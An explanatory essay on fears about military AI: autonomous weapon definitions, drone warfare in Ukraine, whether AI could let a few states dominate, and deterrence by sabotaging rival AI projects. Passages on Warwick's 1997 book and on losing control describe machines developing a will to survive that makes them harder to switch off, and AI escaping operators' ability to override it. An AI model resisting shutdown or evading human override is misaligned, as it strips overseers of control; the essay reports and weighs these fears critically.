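# Fears about military AI and robots: dominance, inequality, accidents and loss of control

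## What are military robots, and what do people fear from them?

Military robots are machines that move or act physically for armed forces, steered either by a person at a distance or by their own software. Early examples from around the Second World War include the German Goliath, a small tracked vehicle full of explosives, and the Soviet teletanks, which crews drove by radio. Most military robots still work by remote control, doing jobs such as scouting and bomb disposal. The most familiar are drones, which fly, drive or sail with nobody on board. People commonly fear four things about these machines and the artificial intelligence (AI) that increasingly runs them: that a few states will use them to dominate the rest, that power and the burdens of war will be shared more unequally, that machines will kill or escalate a conflict by accident, and that they will escape human control.

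### Who picks the target

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition comes from the US Department of Defense, which issued its policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It depends on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the software, so even a crude machine can qualify. Countries have never agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

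Soldiers and scholars usually describe the operator's role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can only stop an attack that the weapon has begun by itself, and a human out of the loop does neither. The Pentagon's 2023 wording, reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service reserves the term "lethal autonomous weapon" for those with the human out of the loop. People who cite the Pentagon can therefore arrive at different totals when they count autonomous weapons.

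The Lupynis, a small Ukrainian attack drone, has a human in the loop because a pilot chooses the target, though an onboard computer can fly the last 500 metres. In a test flight that a reporter watched for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a pilot steered the drone by its camera, selected a car on his monitor and let go of the stick when a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The computer then flew the drone to the car, using a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles and tanks.

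The usual example of a weapon with a human on the loop is the gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles. It tracks and fires by itself because a missile leaves too little time for a human decision, but a sailor can shut it off. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that dozens of countries have used such guns for years. The Israeli Harpy takes the human out of the loop. Since the early 1990s, it has been able to detect, fly at and destroy an enemy radar without an operator confirming the choice. A newer example is the Russian V2U, a loitering munition that appeared in February 2025. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until they find something to dive into. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without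 an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

These drones behave differently when the enemy jams their radio link. The pilot of an ordinary remotely flown drone can no longer steer it to a target. A Lupynis that has already locked on continues to the target its pilot chose. A V2U keeps searching and, if the reports are right, chooses a target itself. Jamming is also much of the reason armies want autonomy. The Lupynis test team told NPR that AI drones are useful because they are hard to jam.

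A weapon can use AI without being autonomous. When assassins killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, an operator more than 1,000 miles away fired the machine gun. Software reportedly corrected for a signal delay of over a second and a half, which let the operator hit a moving target. Even a weapon that can act alone may be used with a human making the decisions. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. As Just Security observes, such a weapon is semi-autonomous only because its users choose to run it that way.

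The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leaves a grey area. An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, and a weapon that attacks the group still counts as semi-autonomous. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends drones against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, the drones may have to search for tanks one by one. According to Just Security, the US directive doesn't make clear whether a person has selected those targets.

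Much military AI does not fire weapons. Decision-support systems, for example, analyse data and propose targets or plans, which people then approve. The US military used one called DART to schedule its logistics in the Gulf War of 1991, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, claimed that DART alone had paid back thirty years of investment in AI. Israel has used AI to track targets in Gaza and Lebanon, and AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports fears that the tools contributed to the soaring number of civilian deaths there. In Ukraine, several units are testing SPECTR, a system that predicts Russian moves and drafts options for commanders, according to *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

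A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. According to Maas and colleagues, Israel sent swarms over Gaza in May 2021 to locate, identify and strike targets. Ukraine also used many small drones at once when it attacked airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, but these appear to have been flown separately rather than as a swarm. Operators picked the targets on their screens, and each drone relied on its own software when the signal dropped.

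### How far autonomy had spread by late 2026

By December 2026 drones dominated the war in Ukraine, but only some of them had any autonomy. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reported that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put the drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%. An estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* credits drones with about 70% of Russian casualties. Neither figure measures autonomy, because a drone that a pilot steers to impact counts the same as one that finds its own target. There are fewer figures on autonomy. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis drone. Russia uses AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv, though the analyst Rob Lee, in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), adds that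 their target recognition still makes many errors. A 2017 survey cited by Maas and colleagues had already found 49 deployed weapon systems that could engage targets without an operator. Yet in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". The two probably differ partly in how they define autonomous weapons, since the survey counted what weapons can do, and armies often keep a person in charge of weapons that could operate without one.

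The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to anticipate systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. In June President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners want the command to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027.

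### Where the fears came from

The word "robot" came into English from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek in which artificial workers rise against the people who made them and wipe out humanity. For decades, this fear of machines that disobey stayed mostly in fiction.

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued in his 1997 book *March of the Machines* that a machine takeover was all but inevitable. He reasoned that economic incentives drive automation, and that arms races add pressure that no government could easily resist to give robot weapons ever more autonomy. He thought machines that can modify themselves may gradually develop something like a will to survive, which would make them harder to switch off. He also expected machines to become more intelligent than people. Reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, John Durant accused Warwick of treating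 computers as if they had human motives, and replied that people use machines, not the other way round. Two Russian physiologists, Medvedev and Aldasheva, pointed out that people could fight rebel machines with other machines.

Warwick's argument about arms races seems to have held up rather well after nearly thirty years. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company builds the Lupynis, told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions in attack while Ukraine refused to do so in defence, because machines decide in microseconds and people take minutes, hours or days. The new American targeting doctrine similarly cites the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries as reasons why complete autonomy may be needed. Neither argument bears on Warwick's further step, from autonomous weapons to machines with a will of their own. A state can hand over the decision to fire because its rival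 has done so, and still have weapons that do only what their designers built them to do.

The first organised opponents of military robots worried about the machines' owners at least as much as about the machines. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against the dangers of military robots to peace and to civilians in war. States began to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014. In July 2015 more than 1,000 AI experts signed an open letter calling for a ban on these weapons and presented it at a conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. In 2017 the campaign film *Slaughterbots* showed the public tiny drones that kill on their own.

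Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, argues in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* that the largest campaigning organisations concentrate on humanitarian harm and neglect strategic risks. These risks are faster decisions, automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily), accidents in systems too complex to follow, and competition between great powers. Most of them could arise without killer robots, for example from a decision-support system in a headquarters.

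### Four separate claims

The fear of dominance is that the states with the best military AI will be able to impose their will on all others by force, with losses they are willing to accept. The fear of inequality is that robots may let rich states fight without losing their own soldiers while people in poorer countries keep dying, and may free rulers from depending on citizens willing to fight. The fear of accidents is that machines will kill people nobody meant to kill, or start or widen a fight nobody chose. The fear of losing control is that operators will no longer be able to predict, restrain or override what an AI system does. In the most extreme version, the machines also build working copies of themselves.

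Each of these fears can come true without the others, but people often cite evidence for one in support of another. Russian drones that misidentify their targets are evidence of accidents but hardly of lost control, because a drone can hit the wrong building while still under human control. Ukraine's success with cheap drones shows that the technology matters in war, but Ukraine had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia, so its success counts, if anything, against the idea that robots help the strongest side win. Reassurances can also address one fear and leave another unanswered. Azhnyuk told NPR that his drones are no more likely to stage an uprising than a warehouse full of artillery shells. That is a fair answer to the fear of lost control, but it doesn't address the fear of accidents, because stored shells can explode by accident.

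Resolving one of these fears can make another worse. An army of robots that never disobeyed would end worries about control, but it would also be exactly what a dictator or anyone seeking dominance needs.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as evidence

Some writers go further and claim that military AI could cause a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues define this as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people across several regions of the world within minutes to several years. They admit that any such threshold is disputable. Theirs falls between the figures in an earlier definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, which treated 10,000 deaths as too few and 10 million as enough. A drone attack that killed 100,000 people in one city would be among the worst atrocities in history, but it would not meet Maas and colleagues'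 definition because it would kill too few people and affect only one region. A state could also dominate others without causing a catastrophe in this sense, since it might hardly have to kill anyone if nobody dared to resist.

The evidence for these claims comes from combat records, experiments, quantitative models and arguments. Combat records show what happened in real fighting, including mistakes, but outsiders can rarely see what the software did. In 2021 a United Nations report described how Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had selected their own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Wreckage doesn't show whether a person or a program made the final decision, and Maas and colleagues found it just as hard to establish whether drones in Ukraine had ever flown in fully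 autonomous mode.

In 2020 DARPA pitted an AI system against a human F-16 pilot in five simulated dogfights, and the AI won them all. In another trial, aircraft released 103 small Perdix drones, which made decisions collectively and closed gaps in their formation. Because one trial was a simulation and the other a demonstration, neither establishes how such systems would cope with an enemy trying to fool them.

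Quantitative models also cover weapons that nobody has used at scale. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, estimated the cost of inflicting 100,000 casualties with tiny armed drones. He assumed that each drone would cost $100 and that half would succeed, then doubled the total to pay for delivery, which gave $40 million. The arithmetic is correct, but whether anyone could build, transport and launch 200,000 such drones at that price depends entirely on whether his assumptions are realistic.

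We have to judge the risk of unprecedented events, such as a robot army turning on its operators, mostly by argument, as Warwick did. Such arguments can be right, and it would be a mistake to wait for humans to lose control before taking them seriously. But an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and Warwick's step from weapons that choose targets to machines that want to survive had much less support than his step about arms races.

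## Could military AI let a few states dominate the rest?

No state has ever dominated the whole world by force, though some have dominated a region. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 people and lost about fifty of its own. Britain then controlled Sudan for more than half a century. People who fear dominance through military AI think a gap like this could open again, between the leading AI states and everyone else. Their argument needs four premises:

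1. Advanced AI gives the side that has it a very large advantage in war.
2. The leading state or bloc keeps its lead, or extends it.
3. Rivals cannot copy the technology, offset it with something else or deter the leader.
4. The leader uses its advantage to impose its will.

All four premises held at Omdurman. The argument is easy to overrate because it fails if any one of them is false today. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about 41%.

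### How a short lead could become permanent

The argument is strongest if AI speeds up weapons research, because a small lead might then become a large one before anyone could react. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that advanced AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. By their estimate, the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI can do the work of human researchers and the AI total rivals the human one, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

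MacAskill and Moorhouse combine several trends in AI progress. Developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train their largest models, and better algorithms make that training roughly three times more efficient each year. Improvements after training add another factor of three, according to an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. Together, these trends increase the effective computing power behind the best models more than thirtyfold each year. To illustrate a century of progress in a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the inventions of the last hundred years squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. At that pace, an army six months behind its rival would be five years behind by ordinary standards.

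A little arithmetic shows what acceleration does to a lead, and what it doesn't do. Suppose two states are half a year apart and the capability of each doubles every year. The leader is then ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If both double every month instead, the same half-year is worth six doublings, or a factor of 64. But the follower is still only half a year behind. For the lead to become permanent, either growth must keep getting faster, so that each month is worth more than the last, or the leader must use its half-year to stop the follower from catching up. (A factor of 64 in research effort is also not a factor of 64 in military strength, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.)

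AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* relies on this kind of acceleration. It concedes that the United States and China are probably only months apart, but holds that a gap of months could become decisive once AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think we may already be seeing the early stages of this process, since AI coding agents do a crucial part of the engineering at AI companies. They also report the usual objection that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this objection, and expect AI to speed up mathematics and software much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

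An AI system could improve a drone's targeting software overnight and send the update to every drone in service, but a new submarine would still need a shipyard, sea trials and a crew. A permanent lead is therefore much more plausible in cyberweapons and software than in the heavy equipment that armies use to take and hold ground, unless AI also speeds up factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it eventually will.

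Anyone who expects a permanent lead also assumes that there is some point at which the leader has won. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticises the race metaphor on the grounds that AI competition has no finish line. RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that a country which loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that AI causes. This seems right if AI advances steadily, but the chance to catch up later would be little help to a country whose rival had already got far enough ahead to disarm it.

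### What better weapons are worth against more weapons

How large an advantage does better technology give? During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple answer that analysts still use. Suppose side A has A drones, each of which destroys *a* enemy drones per minute, and side B has B drones, each of which destroys *b*. Then A shrinks at the rate bB and B shrinks at the rate aA. It follows that the quantity aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle, because the two sides' losses cancel out exactly. The side with the larger product of quality and number squared wins:

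strength = quality × number²

So 1,000 drones that are four times as effective as ordinary ones have a strength of 4 × 1,000² = 4 million, the same as 2,000 ordinary drones (1 × 2,000² = 4 million). Doubling the number of drones adds as much strength as making each one four times as effective. A general should therefore buy the better drone only if it costs less than twice as much.

Numbers matter so much in this calculation because all the drones fight at once. If the 2,000 ordinary drones arrive in two waves of 1,000, the better force destroys the first wave with 866 drones left, then destroys the second with 707 left. Communications and coordination therefore matter a great deal, and AI may be as important for getting a thousand drones to the same fight as for making each one more accurate.

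Lanchester's assumptions are demanding. Every drone must be able to find and hit any enemy drone, and must switch to a new target as soon as the old one is destroyed. All drones on a side must be alike, and neither side can bring in reinforcements or change its tactics. Most attack drones in Ukraine break an even more basic assumption, that a drone can keep fighting after it hits a target, because they explode on impact. The number of hits is then the number launched times the chance that each one hits, so quality matters as much as quantity. A thousand drones that hit 80% of the time do as much damage as 4,000 that hit 20% of the time, whereas under Lanchester's assumptions they would match only 2,000. Lanchester's equations have had mixed results when fitted to real battles, so they are better for understanding why numbers matter than for predicting who will win.

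Mass production can help a weaker state by letting it compete with weapons it can afford. A country that could never match its enemy's fighter jets may be able to build drones in workshops, and many cheap machines can overwhelm a few expensive ones. But the enemy can build cheap drones too. If one state builds three times as many drones as another, the smaller producer needs drones nine times as effective to match it under the square law. Better software probably won't close that gap for long, because a large producer that obtains equally good software can copy it onto every drone at almost no cost.

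### Whether growing numbers favour attack or defence

Dominance also depends on how easy defence is, since even a rich and advanced state will struggle to conquer others that can easily defend themselves. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and some cyberattacks. They found that when both sides increase their forces in proportion, the growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

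In the invasion model, an attacker can cross a border at ten points, each with room for at most one unit of troops. An attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. If each side has one unit in total, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point, and 0.8 units of attackers get through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units get through. With four, the figure falls to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because the defender then has enough troops at every point to stop the attack.

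A similar model covers software flaws. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some of them at random. If each finds five, the attacker will have, on average, 2.5 that the defender missed. If each finds nine, that average falls to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. AI that finds flaws quickly might therefore make cyberattacks easier for a while and then much harder, provided defenders fix old flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

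Missiles seem to be different, in that more missiles on both sides means more hits, since a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, about two out of ten missiles get through against ten interceptors, and about 200 out of a thousand against a thousand. Drone swarms may fall somewhere in between. Defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate and attack several intruders in turn, so they might eventually fill the air around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it "plausible but far from certain" that growing swarms will end up favouring the defender. They add that their result matters less if guns or other weapons turn out to be the main defence against drones.

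Other researchers have questioned the common belief that drones favour attack. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) draws on radar engineering and air defence research to challenge the claim that drones can defeat modern air defences. *Swords and Shields*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, leaves the question open because the answer depends on which uses of autonomy matter most, how reliable they are when an enemy interferes, and what they cost.

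Strong defences make dominance harder when they help small states resist invasion. But a leading state with an almost perfect defence against missiles would no longer have to fear retaliation, so it could threaten others much more freely.

### What the drone war in Ukraine shows

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether cheap drones help the weaker side. In July 2026, President Zelensky claimed that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*). He said people had doubted him when he first promised one million.

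Ukraine's drone output is clearly enormous, but the exact figure is hard to trust. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament who now serves in the army, says Ukraine planned to make 8 to 9 million FPV ("first-person view") drones in 2026. Pilots steer these through the drone's camera. The same article puts the output of bomber and interceptor drones even higher. If both statements were true, the total would be at least 16 million, well above Zelensky's claim. The headline of the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is misleading, because the ministry was describing purchases, not production. Its orders were 5.5 times as large as a year earlier, and deliveries were almost 3.7 times as large, which is an increase of about 270% rather than 370%.

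On the ground, drones have mostly helped the defender. Firsov told UA.News that Russian assault groups once had dozens of soldiers and now often have only a few, because Ukrainian crews can watch them approach and hit them quickly. This fits the idea of closing gaps, because an army with enough drones can cover a long front with few soldiers.

Russia has also used mass production, expanding its drone works at Alabuga in Tatarstan and sending waves of long-range drones, including decoys, against targets deep inside Ukraine. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracks weekly launches and interceptions from January to October. Ukraine answered with interceptor drones, which flew nearly 55% more combat missions in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. In the week of 11 to 17 May, Russia launched 2,500 drones, and Ukrainian interceptors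 shot them down at a high rate. Russian launches then fell noticeably.

In June Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones, and in July about 1,500. The share that Ukraine stopped fell because it had not yet mass-produced interceptors built for jet-powered targets. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate this. In May Ukraine had been winning a contest in which both sides added more of the same weapon, but Russia then changed the weapon. Models like Garfinkel and Dafoe's don't account for such a change, since they cover only the first kind of contest.

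Russia and Ukraine both depend on foreign suppliers for their drones. Harasym and colleagues report that a Chinese state-owned company sent Russia 46 tonnes of raw materials for the carbon fibre in its drones. Ukrainian manufacturers have also relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. Ukraine's output depends on foreign money as well. The Kyiv Independent reports that the European Union paid out €1.2 billion on 7 October and that another €15.4 billion in EU defence support for 2026 remained unused. So if drones have levelled the fight between Ukraine and Russia, this has depended on parts from one industrial giant and money from a group of rich states. China could do great damage to either army's drone supply by refusing to supply that side.

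The largest military powers are still learning from this war. Under a programme called Drone Dominance, the Pentagon ordered an additional 1,320 attack drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones, according to UA.News. At the rate Zelensky claimed, Ukraine makes that many drones in about 70 minutes. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years under an earlier programme, Replicator, but by most accounts it fell well short. China displayed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The parade showed little about how well these machines would fight, but China could almost certainly build small drones in vast numbers, because Chinese companies already make most of the world's civilian ones.

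Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones could help Taiwan wear down an invading Chinese force and disrupt its supplies. They say this would require, among other things, affordable drones, production that can survive an attack and new military doctrine. Taiwan would also be fighting China, on which much of the world's drone industry depends.

The war in Ukraine is therefore good evidence that a weaker state can use cheap drones to hold off a stronger one, at least if it has rich allies. It is very little evidence about a future lead in advanced AI, which might not spread as easily. Both armies use fairly simple software and parts that almost anyone can buy, and each has copied or countered the other's improvements within months. The dominance argument supposes that one side has AI its enemy can't understand or match, and neither army has had that.

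### Who can adopt military AI, and who can copy it

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the adoption of a military innovation depends on how much money it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it well. He calls this adoption capacity theory. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich states adopt it quickly and the inventor's lead is short. If it is cheap but needs a new kind of organisation, young and flexible groups often gain the most, as some terrorist groups did with suicide bombing. Aircraft carriers needed both money and reorganisation. Britain pioneered them, but the United States and Japan did more to build a new way of fighting around them, and few other navies followed.

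Small drones are cheap, so by this theory the best-organised armies should use them best. Ukraine looks like a good example. In the first eight months of 2026, its defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment, nearly 91% of them from Ukrainian companies, according to UA.News. A richer army that takes years to approve a single drone could easily fall behind one that tries hundreds. The most advanced AI, however, costs so much to develop that most states can't build it. Even a state with the best model could gain little if its officers distrusted it or its procurement office took five years to put it into a vehicle.

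In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that modern weapons have become so complex that rivals can no longer copy them easily, even with stolen plans. Before the First World War, Germany imitated Britain's new battleship, the *Dreadnought*, within a few years. China found it much harder to match America's most advanced fighter jets, despite extensive espionage. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers and the routines of companies, so spies can't get it by copying files. If Gilli and Gilli are right, a lead in complex weapons can last for decades, which supports the argument that military AI could let a few states dominate the rest.

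A trained AI model, however, is a file, and a thief could run it without understanding how the engineers trained it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, given the state of security in 2025. Gilli and Gilli's argument still applies to the rest of the system, such as the chips that run the model and the sensors and aircraft it uses. A thief would also have to keep stealing, because a stolen copy would soon be out of date if progress were rapid. So theft probably shortens a lead without reliably ending it, and better AI-run security could one day make theft much harder.

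### Nuclear weapons as a limit on dominance

A state with military AI that its rivals can't copy may still have to fear those rivals. The political scientist James Fearon makes this case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He doubts that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in one strike or block every missile fired in return. Either task would be enormously complicated, and nobody could test the plan in realistic conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find another way to deliver a bomb. So even a state with a much larger economy and a far better army couldn't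 safely invade such a rival.

Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear weapons and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attack has only about a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two will survive. Almost no victory would be worth two nuclear explosions in large cities. But the chances may not be independent. An attacker that found a single flaw in the rival's command system might disable many weapons at once, and advanced AI might be very good at finding such flaws. Disconnected systems, submarine crews with their own orders and other backups exist partly to prevent this.

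Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that no missile can get through. They also point out that humans judging whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it doesn't make either answer more likely. Some physical limits, such as how far away a sensor can detect a submarine through seawater, would still apply to a superintelligence.

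Nuclear deterrence protects only the nine states with nuclear weapons and the allies they defend. It is much easier to imagine an AI power dominating the rest, because it could attack them without risking its own cities. Controlling a country after defeating it is harder. The United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks, then spent years failing to get the political order it wanted. Soldiers' deaths wear down support at home for such occupations, so this limit on strong states might weaken if robots could patrol streets and search houses instead. Debates about the superpowers may therefore understate how much people in non-nuclear states have to fear from military AI.

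Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe. If a government thinks its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike, it may attack first, even if it is wrong. So states could still race dangerously for dominance even if nuclear weapons prevent any of them from achieving it.

### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower attacks because the other could destroy it in return. A state close to building superintelligence would alarm its rivals, because it might dominate them if it succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the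 AI. To deter it, the rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, first by secretly spoiling the model's training, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that this threat lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so it is hard to say which step justifies sabotage. A state might hide its project, or its rivals might misjudge how dangerous it is. Sabotage might fail, since the target could rebuild its data centres or move the work elsewhere. The threat might also be hard to believe. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might accept a stronger America rather than risk nuclear war by launching such an attack on an American AI project.

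In the comments under their article, a contributor to the MAIM paper argued that thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help would be a clear enough red line, and that the process would take months, giving rivals time to detect and disrupt it. The contributor added that stealing a model counts as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. This sort of deterrence would need sabotage to work only during those months, which is an easier requirement than the one nuclear weapons must meet. It would still depend on good spies and effective sabotage.

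Several other works also say that this kind of deterrence depends on these conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to disrupt it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats it as a key assumption that outsiders can detect dangerous progress in time to stop it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that if AI made data centres safe from cyberattack, missiles might be the only remaining threat, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. AI that is good at defending networks could therefore weaken deterrence just when the stakes are highest.

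Analysts also disagree about whether the threat is legitimate. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called it "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers answers that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a bid for superintelligence can itself amount to an act of war. That claim seems too strong while so much AI development looks like ordinary business. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. But they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to prevent an unfavourable shift in power.

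Other proposals are meant to make a lead less frightening rather than to threaten the leader. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient so that the country can deter conflict without an all-out race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint and assurances. These proposals are less likely to start a war, but they require a government to stay calm while a rival may be gaining an irreversible advantage.

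None of these proposals would help smaller countries much. Few governments could disable a well-defended data centre in America or China, so a balance of sabotage would mostly keep those two states from dominating each other. It might leave both far stronger than everyone else.

### Would the leader use its advantage?

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. It didn't conquer the Soviet Union or even stop it from building the bomb. This is some evidence that a leading state may not use a temporary advantage, but the comparison is loose. The United States had few bombs in those years, faced a huge Soviet army in Europe, and had just fought a world war. A state that could disarm its rivals with cyberattacks and robots, while losing almost none of its own soldiers, would have much less reason to hold back.

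The leading state might also have a defensive reason to act. If a six-month lead is decisive, a rival's similar project could be decisive six months later. A government with no wish to rule the world might still shut down every competing programme abroad, because it couldn't be sure how the next owner of the technology would behave. Other countries would then have to accept inspections and limits that the leader need not accept, which is a form of dominance even if the leader never occupies any territory.

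Its rivals could not reliably tell in advance whether it would stop there. AI Frontiers gives the example of Russia, which would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The promise would not bind the next president or anyone inside the state who seized control of the system. A government responding to a rival's lead would therefore have to judge what the rival could do, and would probably fear the worst.

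## Do robots make war easier for rich states and worse for poor ones?

Governments usually face political opposition at home when their own soldiers die in war. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons will reduce this opposition and so make wars more common. In their account, as machines replace soldiers, fewer of the attacker's people die, voters and legislators object less, and leaders begin wars they would otherwise have avoided. The argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI, and it assumes for the sake of argument that the weapons kill no more civilians than ordinary armies do. They think better weapons make the problem worse, because they replace more soldiers and so reduce opposition further.

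The effect of military robots probably depends on how evenly matched the two sides are. A strong state could invade a weak one with less opposition at home. The weak state, unable to inflict many casualties on the battlefield, may turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians. Two equally strong states would be less likely to risk an invasion, but they may be more tempted into small clashes when only machines are at stake, and these could grow into a large war.

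### Why cheaper wars could mean more wars

A weak state might give in to a stronger one, and then making war easier would not lead to more of it. The political scientist Erik Gartzke addresses this possibility in *Blood and robots* (2019), using James Fearon's theory that war is a failure of bargaining. Since fighting harms both sides, there is nearly always some deal that both would prefer to war, and they fight when they can't find it or can't trust each other to keep it.

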